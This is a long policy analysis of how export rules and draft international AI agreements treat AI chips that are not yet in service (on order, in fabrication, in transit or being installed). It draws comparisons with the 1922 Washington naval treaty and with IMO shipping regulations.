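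By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China, but Beijing had not let them into the mainland. The two governments could therefore have disagreed about whether the chips had been delivered.

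The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China, which included the H200, were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or only $4,000 per chip if 600,000 were sold. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in China in late October, or more than $110,000 per chip. Even after a large allowance for resellers' profits and the rest of the server, $4,000 is far too low. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before the middle of July. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the waiting chips as sales to Chinese customers, or there were fewer of them than reported.

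On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She later told CNBC that the company no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

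It is unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong, and so who will bear the loss if they never leave. These chips should be easier to redirect than the H20s, since customers elsewhere already use the same model and have been paying more to rent older Nvidia chips. The price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year, and Sen reports that some chips reached buyers there through intermediaries. A large stock stuck near customers willing to pay such prices would obviously tempt smugglers.

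The US government carried less of this risk than the companies did. It collected the tariff when chips entered the United States, before anyone knew whether China would admit them.

### A new rule for chips already installed

The rule of November 2026 also applied to accelerators that had already reached their owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the existing restrictions. For example, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia.

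The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that owners of chips already installed abroad also need authorisation if they later start using them this way.

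Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they could face restrictions on future chip purchases. An operator that didn't get one would keep its chips but could lose the customers it had bought them for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised operators to check immediately who ultimately owned their customers. In December 2026, nobody yet knew how many operators would get licences.

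The rule also applied to some chips still at the factory. Manufacturers and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has official approval or comes from a listed country. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for unapproved designers from other countries, notably Israel.

The sharpest dispute is over whether past conduct was legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says the rule has always covered renting out the chips' computing power. If so, operators who thought they were complying have been breaking the law for three years.

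The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule makes that reading hard to accept. In it, the Bureau asked the public what additional regulations it might need for cloud companies whose customers were developing large AI models. It would have had less reason to ask if it thought the existing wording already stopped Chinese companies from renting the chips.

### Industry's complaints about short notice

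The time that companies had to prepare varied greatly, as the table shows.

| Measure | Became public | Took effect | Relief included |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 7 October 2022 | Same day for chips | One month for goods on the dock or in transit |
| October 2023 rule | 17 October 2023 | 17 November, but on 23 October for Nvidia's main chips | Assembly and testing for customers elsewhere |
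| January 2025 rule | 13 January 2025 | Compliance due 15 May, never enforced | One month for ordered goods aboard a carrier |
| H20 requirement | 15 April 2025 | 9 April | No grace period |
| November 2026 rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November | 90 days for data centres with existing customers |

Companies complained about the 2022 rule in particular. They wanted the Bureau to consult industry before publishing a rule and to allow more time before it took effect. One commenter said officials had not seemed ready to explain the rule. Another warned that smaller companies would refuse lawful sales because they could not work out what the rule allowed.

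The Bureau accepted that a longer delay would reduce confusion. But it argued that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Hughes had avoided the same problem in 1921 by setting his cut-off for smaller warships one day before his speech.

In January 2025 the Bureau did the opposite and allowed four months for compliance, because it wanted the rules to be transparent and predictable. Earlier rules already covered China, and most of the countries newly affected were ones where the United States still wanted to sell chips. Stockpiling was still a risk, since a country that expected an import limit in May could buy as much as possible before then.

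The argument for secrecy is strongest when the buyer is the target and can stockpile quickly. It is a weaker reason to refuse a short grace period for goods that already exist. Nvidia could not have made many more H20s in a few weeks, so the government could have let it deliver a fixed number of finished chips without causing a rush of new production. But those chips would still have gone to China, which the government wanted to prevent.

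### Who paid for the stranded chips

In the H20 case, the loss fell mainly on Nvidia, which designed the chips. Its charge included commitments to suppliers, so it absorbed at least part of their loss. The government did not compensate Nvidia. American shipyard suppliers had recovered money in the 1920s because the Navy, their customer, had cancelled its own orders, whereas in 2025 the government was only regulating a sale between two companies.

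Chinese customers lost the chips they had ordered, and the price of an H200 server suggests they paid heavily for whatever they could still get.

The November 2026 rule may cost Nvidia much less than its scope suggests. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast it could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but that Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, though her reasoning is sound as long as demand exceeds supply.

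Chips designed for China do not have that protection, and Nvidia is selling a new one. Sen, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion. The cards comply with the current rules, as the H20 did until 9 April 2025. When the government imposed the H20 requirement, Nvidia estimated its lost sales at $2.5 billion for that quarter and about $8 billion for the next. A similar notice for the new card could block sales worth more than three times that total.

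## What draft AI agreements say about chips not yet in service

The American export rules controlled who could buy accelerators. Private researchers have drafted agreements that would go further and track almost all of them. One of these, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would cause human extinction. The draft would ban work towards such an AI. It calls itself illustrative and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

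The draft limits training, the process that creates or changes an AI model, rather than capping the number of chips. Member states would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and report smaller runs above $10^{22}$ in advance. The chip rules help inspectors check those limits, since they cannot watch chips they have not found. An unfinished AI chip therefore matters under this draft mainly because somebody might divert it before it reaches a building that inspectors visit, whereas the concern about unfinished battleships in 1921 was that they would add to a fleet.

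### The duties in Articles V and VI

Article V applies to any group of accelerators with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each member state would have four main duties:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, it must find all such groups on its territory and move them into facilities that it has declared to an international agency.
- By the same deadline, it must send the agency a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.
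- It must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, at home or abroad, so that the agency can observe.
- It must treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission.

The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. The notes to Article V in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

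Under Article VI, monitoring would start when factories make the processor dies and memory, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transport until installation in a declared facility. A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chips could normally be sold between member states but not to other countries. In its notes to this article, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes such monitoring as feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC alone has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processor dies.

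### What the draft leaves open

The draft covers chips from the factory onwards, but it has few rules for those partway through the pipeline when the treaty takes effect. The table compares the text with each stage.

| State of the chips | What the draft requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, not started | Nothing until production begins | Whether the order stands, and who pays if it does not |
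| In fabrication | Monitoring, or a halt | What happens to half-processed wafers after a halt |
| Loose dies and memory | Monitoring of the plants | How to count them towards the threshold |
| In transit | 14 days' notice | Shipments already on their way on the first day |
| Delivered but not installed | A declared facility, if above the threshold | Whether a warehouse can be one permanently |

The rule on unmonitored factories could cause the most trouble. TSMC would have many half-processed wafers on the day the treaty took effect. If inspectors were not yet in place, its factories would have to stop, and the draft has no rule on whether they could finish those wafers first. The draft leaves most such details to unwritten annexes.

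Shipments are a smaller problem. If a chip was already on an aircraft when the treaty took effect, nobody could have given the treaty's 14 days' notice for it, and the draft has no savings clause exempting goods in transit, like those in the American export rules. Negotiators could fix this by having the notices start two weeks before the treaty takes effect.

The draft treats chips in the same place as a group, whether or not anyone has connected them, so it can cover chips waiting for installation. One of its examples is a single Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72. An assembly plant with one finished rack would be over the threshold, as would a warehouse with a few crates of chips. Loose dies are harder to classify. A die arguably meets the draft's definition of an AI chip, but it cannot compute anything useful until a plant has packaged it.

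The 120 days are also long compared with the industry's growth. If the installed stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by a factor of

$2.6^{120/365} \approx 1.37$

before the first register is due. Unless deliveries stopped, the register would describe a stock 37 per cent larger than the one that existed when the treaty took effect. A buyer would gain less from rushing than under a cap, because the new chips would go under inspection too. But it could still use them to run existing models, and some might disappear before anyone had listed them.

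### The later version and its production limits

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the book's draft, revised it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The revision replaces the large international agency with a council led by the United States and China, with a technical body under it. It keeps the 120-day deadline and the threshold of 16 H100s, but requires the technical body to approve each transfer of chips instead of just observing it.

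Their most important addition for unfinished chips is a power to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while stopping any state from building up a stock it could use after leaving the agreement. If a council used this power, the agreement would be close to a chip cap.

An agreement that allowed only replacement chips would face the problem that unfinished warships posed for the delegates in 1921. Suppose an accelerator lasts five years, so that 20 per cent of the installed stock is replaced each year. At recent growth rates, a nine-month pipeline holds about 105 per cent of the installed stock, or roughly five years' worth of replacements. All the replacements allowed for those years would already be on order or in production when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues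 do not settle whether those chips would count against the limit.

The draft agreements discuss compensation. Governments could buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs into monitored facilities, or buy broken ones at a lower price. The American government could also take private chips for public use if it paid for them. These measures all concern chips that somebody already has, so they would not help Nvidia with the $390 billion it had promised its suppliers by October 2026.

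The revised text also contains two conflicting timetables. Article V gives states 120 days to register every group of chips above the threshold. In an appendix, states are expected to find groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but they have two years to find the smallest. The appendix is more realistic, and the delay in finding the smallest groups matters less because most chips are in a few large data centres.

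Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings under the same title, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes essentially the same chip rules. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worked on verification methods during 2026, but its November publication list had no newer draft.

### Registries that begin at the factory or with the owner

Other proposals would count chips without necessarily restricting them, and they start counting at different stages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners and data-centre operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the record after each sale. This registry could include finished chips in a warehouse, but it would probably miss wafers and loose dies.

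*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that would start at the factory. Chipmakers would report how many chips they produced, their specifications and who bought them. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs documents and the purchase and deployment records of large users. Subtracting the chips in use from the chips produced would give a rough count of the rest, including any that smugglers had diverted. The registry would not itself restrict trade.

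*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys techniques for verifying and enforcing hardware agreements, such as chip tracking and inspections. It deliberately considers only whether they are technically feasible and leaves out legal and commercial problems such as cancelled orders and half-paid contracts.

### How these proposals use the 1922 treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent on two points. It set limits below the size of existing fleets, which forced navies to scrap dozens of capital ships, and it required them to declare their ships and report replacements. A footnote in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the treaty listed by name the ships to be scrapped.

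Both uses of the precedent are fair, but neither draws on the treaty's treatment of unfinished ships. That omission makes sense for an agreement that lets states keep their chips, but it is harder to justify once the agreement also limits production. The researchers say that precedents in general show that a measure is politically possible, not that it will work.

Industry statements on pacing AI from 2026 are much less specific. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes its main request, that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Those tools could include chip tracking, but the request does not mention it. Dario Amodei,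 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the signatories, had mentioned export controls on chips in a June essay, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but such controls are not a chip cap.

### What could happen to surplus accelerators

The naval treaty let a few hulls that were due to be scrapped be converted into aircraft carriers. The drafts contain several possible counterparts to this conversion, under which a state may keep chips but not use them freely. None of the drafts gives the time needed to reverse these measures, so the times below are rough estimates based partly on the production and installation times given earlier.

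| Treatment | What undoing it would take | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models under inspection | Expelling the inspectors | None |
| Slow connections between chips | New cables and switches | Days to weeks |
| Switched off under seal, still installed | Breaking the seals | Hours to days |
| In storage, not installed | Installation in a powered building | About a month or more |
| Locked unless other states renew a licence | Defeating the lock | Unknown |
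| Destroyed | Making new chips | About nine months, if factories are running |

The mildest treatment lets owners keep running existing AI models, which specialists call inference, as long as they do not train new ones. Article VII of both drafts lists ways to check this. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to confirm that the owner described it truthfully. But if the inspectors left, a forbidden training run would take only about

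$t = \dfrac{C}{N \times 10^{15}}$ seconds,

where $C$ is the number of operations in the run and $N$ is the number of H100s. The formula assumes that the chips work at half their maximum speed. With 100,000 H100s, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would take less than three hours. Even one a hundred times larger would take only 12 days.

A physical restriction would give other states more time to react. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting them with slow cables that allow only inference. This would be fairly easy to inspect but also easy to reverse, since changing cables and switches should take less time than installing a new system. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction further, which is one reason the drafts restrict research on them.

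Inference may not stay harmless either. In 2025 the same researchers thought existing models could do little to help create superintelligence, but they warned that the rules would have to cover inference once that changed. In their July 2026 letter (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), the employees say leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, chips that only run existing models could speed up the work the agreement is meant to stop.

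When inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them off and prove that they stay off. This is comparatively easy to check because running chips use so much power. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors could also use seals and cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites, where it relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. An owner willing to be caught could still restart sealed racks quickly. Storing the chips in crates would be safer, especially far from any data centre with spare power. Scher and colleagues also mention placing key equipment in a third country, which could seize it if the owner left the agreement.

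Altering the chips themselves could make a restriction last longer. A United Nations advisory brief (2025) describes two ways to verify AI development through computing power, controlling chip movements and changing hardware design. For example, a chip might stop working unless several governments regularly renewed its licence, or each side might install a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

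These locks are not ready. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that locks able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months. They hope that fitting locks to existing chips would take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Software updates would be faster, but owners could refuse them, and a determined government could probably break the security of current chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still suggests combining software updates, better security and operating licences to make finished chips useful only for inference.

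Unfinished accelerators may be easier to alter than installed ones, because they still have to pass through a few packaging and assembly plants. But converting a chip by software would be much less permanent than converting a warship. Turning the carrier Lexington back into a battlecruiser would have taken years of visible work in a shipyard, whereas a chip limited by software keeps its full physical capacity.

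Destruction is the only treatment an owner cannot reverse, but new chips could still replace the destroyed ones while factories kept running. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states also dismantled the chip supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They reject this option because existing AI services are useful and they believe inspectors can monitor the chips.

### The case against hardware limits

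R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* draws the opposite lesson from the 1922 treaty. It argues that Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely against rivals whose navies had spent years planning around the limits. It also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", so states could not tell whether a rival was complying.

The tonnage argument conflates a model's capability with a chip's computing power. Nobody has a reliable measure of how capable a model will be, but a chip's computing power is at least as easy to define as a ship's displacement. Reported tonnages were also less reliable than the comparison implies, since Japan understated Akagi's by more than 3,000 tons and no other government exposed it.

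The argument about withdrawal is stronger, and it applies to chips even more than to battleships. Japan's rivals had some warning because the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936 and a new battleship took years to build. A state with 100,000 accelerators could complete a large training run in days. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its chips. A government set on leaving would have little reason to comply, and they admit that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed. Locks controlled by other states would work better, but they do not exist.

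Another objection is that hardware matters less than it used to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the best chips no longer guarantee a lead in AI as clearly as they once did. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold equivalent to 16 H100s today would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to have the same effect. A December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the computing needed to match existing models might fall as much as 60-fold a year, which would push the threshold below a single chip within a year. The drafts therefore restrict AI research as well, which implicitly concedes that chip limits alone would not work for long.

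Some critics expect countries outside the agreement to build dangerous AI anyway. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a reply on the forum LessWrong that members who controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter or detect such projects without every country joining. That is plausible for countries that must import their chips, but less convincing for chips that have already left the legal market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Used together, 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in an afternoon.

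## Rules for chips on order, in fabrication, in transit and being installed

The draft agreements would track accelerators from the factory to the data centre, but they mostly don't specify what happens to chips that are not yet in service when the agreement takes effect. Negotiators could cancel these chips, or let makers finish them and count them against the owner's cap. They could also let owners take a new chip only when they retire an older one, restrict the finished chips to uses such as running existing models, or have the chips stored under inspectors' supervision.

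The naval powers used most of these rules in 1922. They cancelled or scrapped most of the unfinished hulls, Japan gave up an old battleship to keep Mutsu, and four hulls became aircraft carriers. None of the draft AI agreements compares the rules stage by stage. The judgements below that cite no source are therefore inferences from the naval record, the American export rules and a recent case in merchant shipping.

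### Who gains from each way of counting

Suppose two parties, A and B, are negotiating a cap. The numbers in the table are invented and stand for millions of chips.

| Stage added to the count | Party A | Party B | Totals so far | B's total as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 10 | 4 | 10 to 4 | 40% |
| Being installed | 1 | 0.2 | 11 to 4.2 | 38% |
| In transit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.5 to 4.5 | 39% |
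| In fabrication | 2 | 1.5 | 13.5 to 6 | 44% |
| On order | 4 | 0.5 | 17.5 to 6.5 | 37% |

B's share is highest if the count stops after fabrication, and lowest if it includes orders. Adding a stage helps B whenever B is stronger in that stage than in the count so far. If the totals so far are $a$ and $b$, and the new stage adds $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$\dfrac{b+\beta}{a+\alpha} > \dfrac{b}{a}$ exactly when $\dfrac{\beta}{\alpha} > \dfrac{b}{a}$.

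B has 75 per cent as many chips in fabrication as A, but only 12.5 per cent as many on order.

Negotiators could compromise by counting a chip in fabrication as half a chip, much as the Americans counted half-built ships in 1921. The totals would then be 12.5 for A and 5.25 for B, or 42 per cent of A's total. That figure would stay between 39 and 44 per cent whatever weight they chose, so a dispute over how finished the wafers are could change it by only about five points.

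A broader count also makes the cap looser. If each party's ceiling equals its count, their combined ceiling is 14 million chips when only installed chips count and 24 million when everything does. B's ceiling would rise from 4 million to 6.5 million, even though its share falls when orders count. Two governments that disagreed about the ratio could settle by counting more chips on both sides, and both could call the result a success.

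The incentives reverse once the ceilings are fixed. Suppose negotiators had agreed on ceilings of 12 million chips for A and 5 million for B. Each party would then want its own unfinished chips left out, because counting everything would force A to give up 5.5 million and B 1.5 million. A would argue for counting orders while the ceilings were under discussion and against it afterwards. Negotiators can prevent this by using one definition of which chips count, both to set the ceilings and to enforce them.

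### Five rules at four stages

The next table gives the main effect of each rule at each stage.

| Rule | On order | In fabrication | In transit | Being installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Cheap, apart from contract claims | Wastes part-made wafers | Means destroying or returning working chips | Means destroying working chips |
| Finish and count | Rewards orders signed on paper | Rewards wafers started early | Small numbers, good records | Simple at large sites |
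| Finish if an older chip retires | Orders wait their turn | Factories slow down but keep working | Needs a place to wait | Owner can swap on site |
| Finish for restricted use | Buyer can choose another design | Makers can still alter the package | Decided on arrival | Slow cables from the start |
| Supervised storage | Nothing to store | Makers can store dies | Sealed at a port or warehouse | Crates or sealed racks |

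### Orders are cheap to invent

Orders would be the hardest stage for inspectors to verify, because an order may exist only as a document. In merchant shipping, for example, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, required cleaner engines on new ships sailing near North America if their keels were laid on or after 1 January 2016. Shipbuilders had known the date for years. TradeWinds (2016) reported that builders in China and Japan had booked up to 200 orders at their own yards before the deadline, intending to sell the ships later without the cost of the new equipment.

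Some of these orders became known years later. In *Now you see them*, Fray (2019) counted 72 contracts that entered a fleet database in 2019 but were dated 2015. They added 6.8 million tons of carrying capacity to the recorded orders, compared with 11.7 million tons from contracts signed in 2019.

A chip cap that counted orders would encourage the same behaviour on a larger scale. If B signed contracts for another 4.5 million chips just before the count, its total would rise from 37 to 63 per cent of A's before any factory had started work. Inspectors could ask to see deposits, but a government could easily arrange those with a chipmaker in its own country.

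Leaving orders out of the count solves this, but someone still has to decide what happens to the contracts. Cancelling them wastes little material, as Britain found when it gave up its battlecruisers early. Chip companies could lose more, since they reserve memory and factory space long in advance. A would also lose eight times as many chips as B, so it would probably resist cancellation.

A gentler rule would keep the contracts in force but let buyers take delivery only as they retire older chips. If a chip lasts five years, A replaces 2 million of its 10 million installed chips each year and would need two years to work through its orders. B replaces 0.8 million a year and would need about seven and a half months. Both would take longer if chips already in fabrication went first. Sellers would still make most of their sales, but later than planned. The ordered model might be out of date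 by then, so the rule should let buyers switch to a newer one within the same limit on computing power.

Buyers could also switch to a chip designed for restricted use, since no wafers would be wasted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips, which could run AI models but not train them, among the tools that need early development. This option will remain mostly theoretical until someone makes a convincing inference-only chip.

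### Wafers started early, like keels

Chips in fabrication are in a small number of buildings. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants support. They also think inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. This works for finished chips, but a half-processed wafer has no memory attached, so inspectors would depend more on the factory's log and the design files.

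How much a maker gains by rushing depends on what counts as a start. Under the IMO's definition, which Fray quotes, a keel counts as laid when a yard has assembled 50 tonnes of a ship or 1 per cent of its structural material, whichever is less. Eight governments complained in a submission, IMO's *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI* (2024), that yards had laid "massive numbers of keels in 2015" and were still building new ships on them in 2022 and later.

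The same submission gives figures for the North Sea and the Baltic, where the date was 1 January 2021. Only 21 per cent of the large ships built in 2021 and 2022 had keels laid in 2021 or later. Ordinary building times explain part of this, because many ships finished in 2021 would have been started the year before, but they cannot explain a keel left unused for seven years.

Starting work early to gain an exemption would be harder for a chip factory than for a shipyard. A yard needs only some steel and space to start a ship, but a wafer needs time on scarce machines from the first steps, so a full factory can start extra AI wafers only by delaying other work. It could still put AI chips ahead of phone chips for a few months, or start wafers and leave them part-processed. A rule that exempted every started wafer would reward both.

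The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not limit unfinished weapons. Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that the treaty's limits covered tanks, artillery and aircraft but not those "in the process of manufacture". This exclusion is sensible if weapons start to count when they leave the factory, because the exemption is then only temporary. European armies presumably also had far more tanks in service than on production lines. By contrast, on the stage times and growth assumed earlier, accelerators still in wafer processing, packaging or testing amount to about 78 per cent of the installed stock, so a count that ignored them would soon be badly out of date.

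If chips were cancelled at this stage, sellers would lose mostly profit. At the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000, A's 2 million chips in fabrication would sell for about $62 billion. At Nvidia's recent gross margin, they would cost about $17 billion to make, and some of that would still be unspent. Chip companies would presumably claim the lost profit, as the American rivet maker did in the 1920s.

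Supervised storage looks better at this stage than later in the pipeline. Factories could finish the wafers, cut and test the dies, and leave them under seal at the plant as stock for future replacements. By the stage times given earlier, a tested die is at most about five months from service, and a finished system in a crate is about one month away. Storing dies instead of finished systems would therefore give other governments more warning if the owner broke the agreement. It would also address a gap in the naval treaty, which let navies keep the guns of ships they had scrapped. But millions of dies fit in a fairly small room, so inspectors would have to seal the trays at the factory because they could not expect to find them later.

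### Chips on their way

Chips in transit are the easiest to write a rule for. They are already finished, and in the example they change B's share by less than one percentage point. Cancelling the shipments would mean destroying the chips or sending them back, which is expensive for so small an effect. Letting them arrive and counting them against the receiver would avoid nearly all of that expense.

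The main risk is that both governments count a chip, or neither does, as could have happened with the H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong in 2026. An agreement could count each chip as the sender's until a declared site in the receiving country recorded its serial number. Scher and colleagues propose that the two governments coordinate the route, custody and receipt of each international shipment, which would produce most of the records this rule needs.

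Future chips might help confirm their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that reply to signals from servers in known places, so that the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply. A chip in a crate has no power, so the method would work only after it arrives.

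Negotiators would also need a time limit, since an owner could otherwise keep chips permanently "in transit" between warehouses. The American savings clauses allowed about a month, which is probably enough for accelerators because they usually travel by air.

### Racks waiting for power

A chip being installed is normally a few weeks from working, and its owner has already paid for it. The obvious rule is to let the owner finish installing the chip and count it toward the owner's ceiling. If that puts the owner over the ceiling, the owner can store the surplus or retire older chips.

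According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy for inspectors to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Small sites could still matter, because owners may be able to train one model across several of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run.

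Restricting how the chips are used is easiest at this point, before technicians have laid the cables, because rewiring a data centre that is already running would interrupt service to its customers. The same work gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link is enough for answering users but not for joining a large training run.

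A restriction on use can also remove the incentive to rush, provided that it covers old chips as well as new ones. The IMO's limit on sulphur in fuel applied to every ship in the North American zone at once, whatever its age. The US government reported in the IMO's *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023) that fine-particle pollution from ships' heavy fuel then fell by an average of 79 per cent at the coastal sites it examined. The engine rule, which spared ships already begun, had done little to reduce pollution in American waters, though it also had other faults, including equipment that often switched off at low speed. The comparison is not entirely fair, because owners can change fuel far more cheaply than engines, but limiting what an existing chip does also costs less than replacing it.

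Governments may object to inspectors at data centres even if they accept them at factories. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on a general obstacle to arms control: the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses to an enemy. A register of every large data centre would help saboteurs. Factory records show how many chips a country is buying but not where it will put them. A cautious government might therefore allow close monitoring of fabrication but only occasional checks of installed chips.

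### One new chip for one old chip

Requiring an owner to retire an old chip for each new one keeps the number of chips constant, but not their computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new chip is three times as powerful as an installed one. Leaving orders aside, A has 3.5 million unfinished or uninstalled chips and B has 2 million. After swapping them one for one, their computing power, measured in millions of old chips, would be

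$6.5 + 3 \times 3.5 = 17$ for A and $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$ for B.

A's computing power rises by 70 per cent and B's doubles, although neither has more chips than before. B's share grows from 40 to 47 per cent. The American part of the Mutsu bargain had the same flaw on a smaller scale, since the United States replaced two old battleships with two that were 63 per cent heavier.

The swap should therefore match computing power, so that an owner retires three old chips for each new one. But A would then have to retire 10.5 million old chips to install its 3.5 million new ones, and it has only 10 million. B would have to retire 6 million and has only 4 million. Owners would not want to scrap every chip they were using, so a replacement rule could cover only some of the new chips in the first year, and the rest would have to go into storage.

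Inspectors can check retirements fairly well if they watch the chips being destroyed, as Scher and colleagues propose. Their ban on salvaging parts would also stop an owner from retiring chips that had already failed and then selling the usable pieces. The naval treaty let a navy keep the old ship until its replacement was complete, which was reasonable when building took years. Technicians can replace a rack in days, so the owner could hand over the old chips before switching on the new ones.

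### Chips made in one country for a buyer in another

Most of the world's accelerators are made in Taiwan for buyers elsewhere, so an agreement must say which government declares them, and the choice can change the ratio between the parties. Suppose 1.5 million of A's 2 million chips in fabrication are in a third country and all of B's are at home. If each party declares only what is on its own territory, A's count through fabrication falls from 13.5 million to 12 million, and B's 6 million rises from 44 to 50 per cent of A's count. Nobody declares the 1.5 million chips abroad unless the third country joins the agreement.

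The naval powers faced a milder version of this problem because their yards also built for foreign customers. The 1922 treaty barred any oversized capital ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member. That wording works for a ban, since two governments can both be responsible for keeping the same ship from being built. Under a cap, each chip should count against only one party's limit, or a chip made in one member state for another would be counted twice.

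Under one workable division, the country with the factory would report the chips it makes, and those chips would count against the ceiling of the buyer's country. Inspectors could then compare the factory country's reports with the buyer's country's count. The treaty's rule on foreign warship orders covered the first part, reporting by the country that built the ships.

This division would also be easier politically than a rule based on territory. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so a rule that counted chips against whoever has jurisdiction over the factory could start a dispute about sovereignty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and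 the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept chip inspectors in the same way without signing anything as a state.

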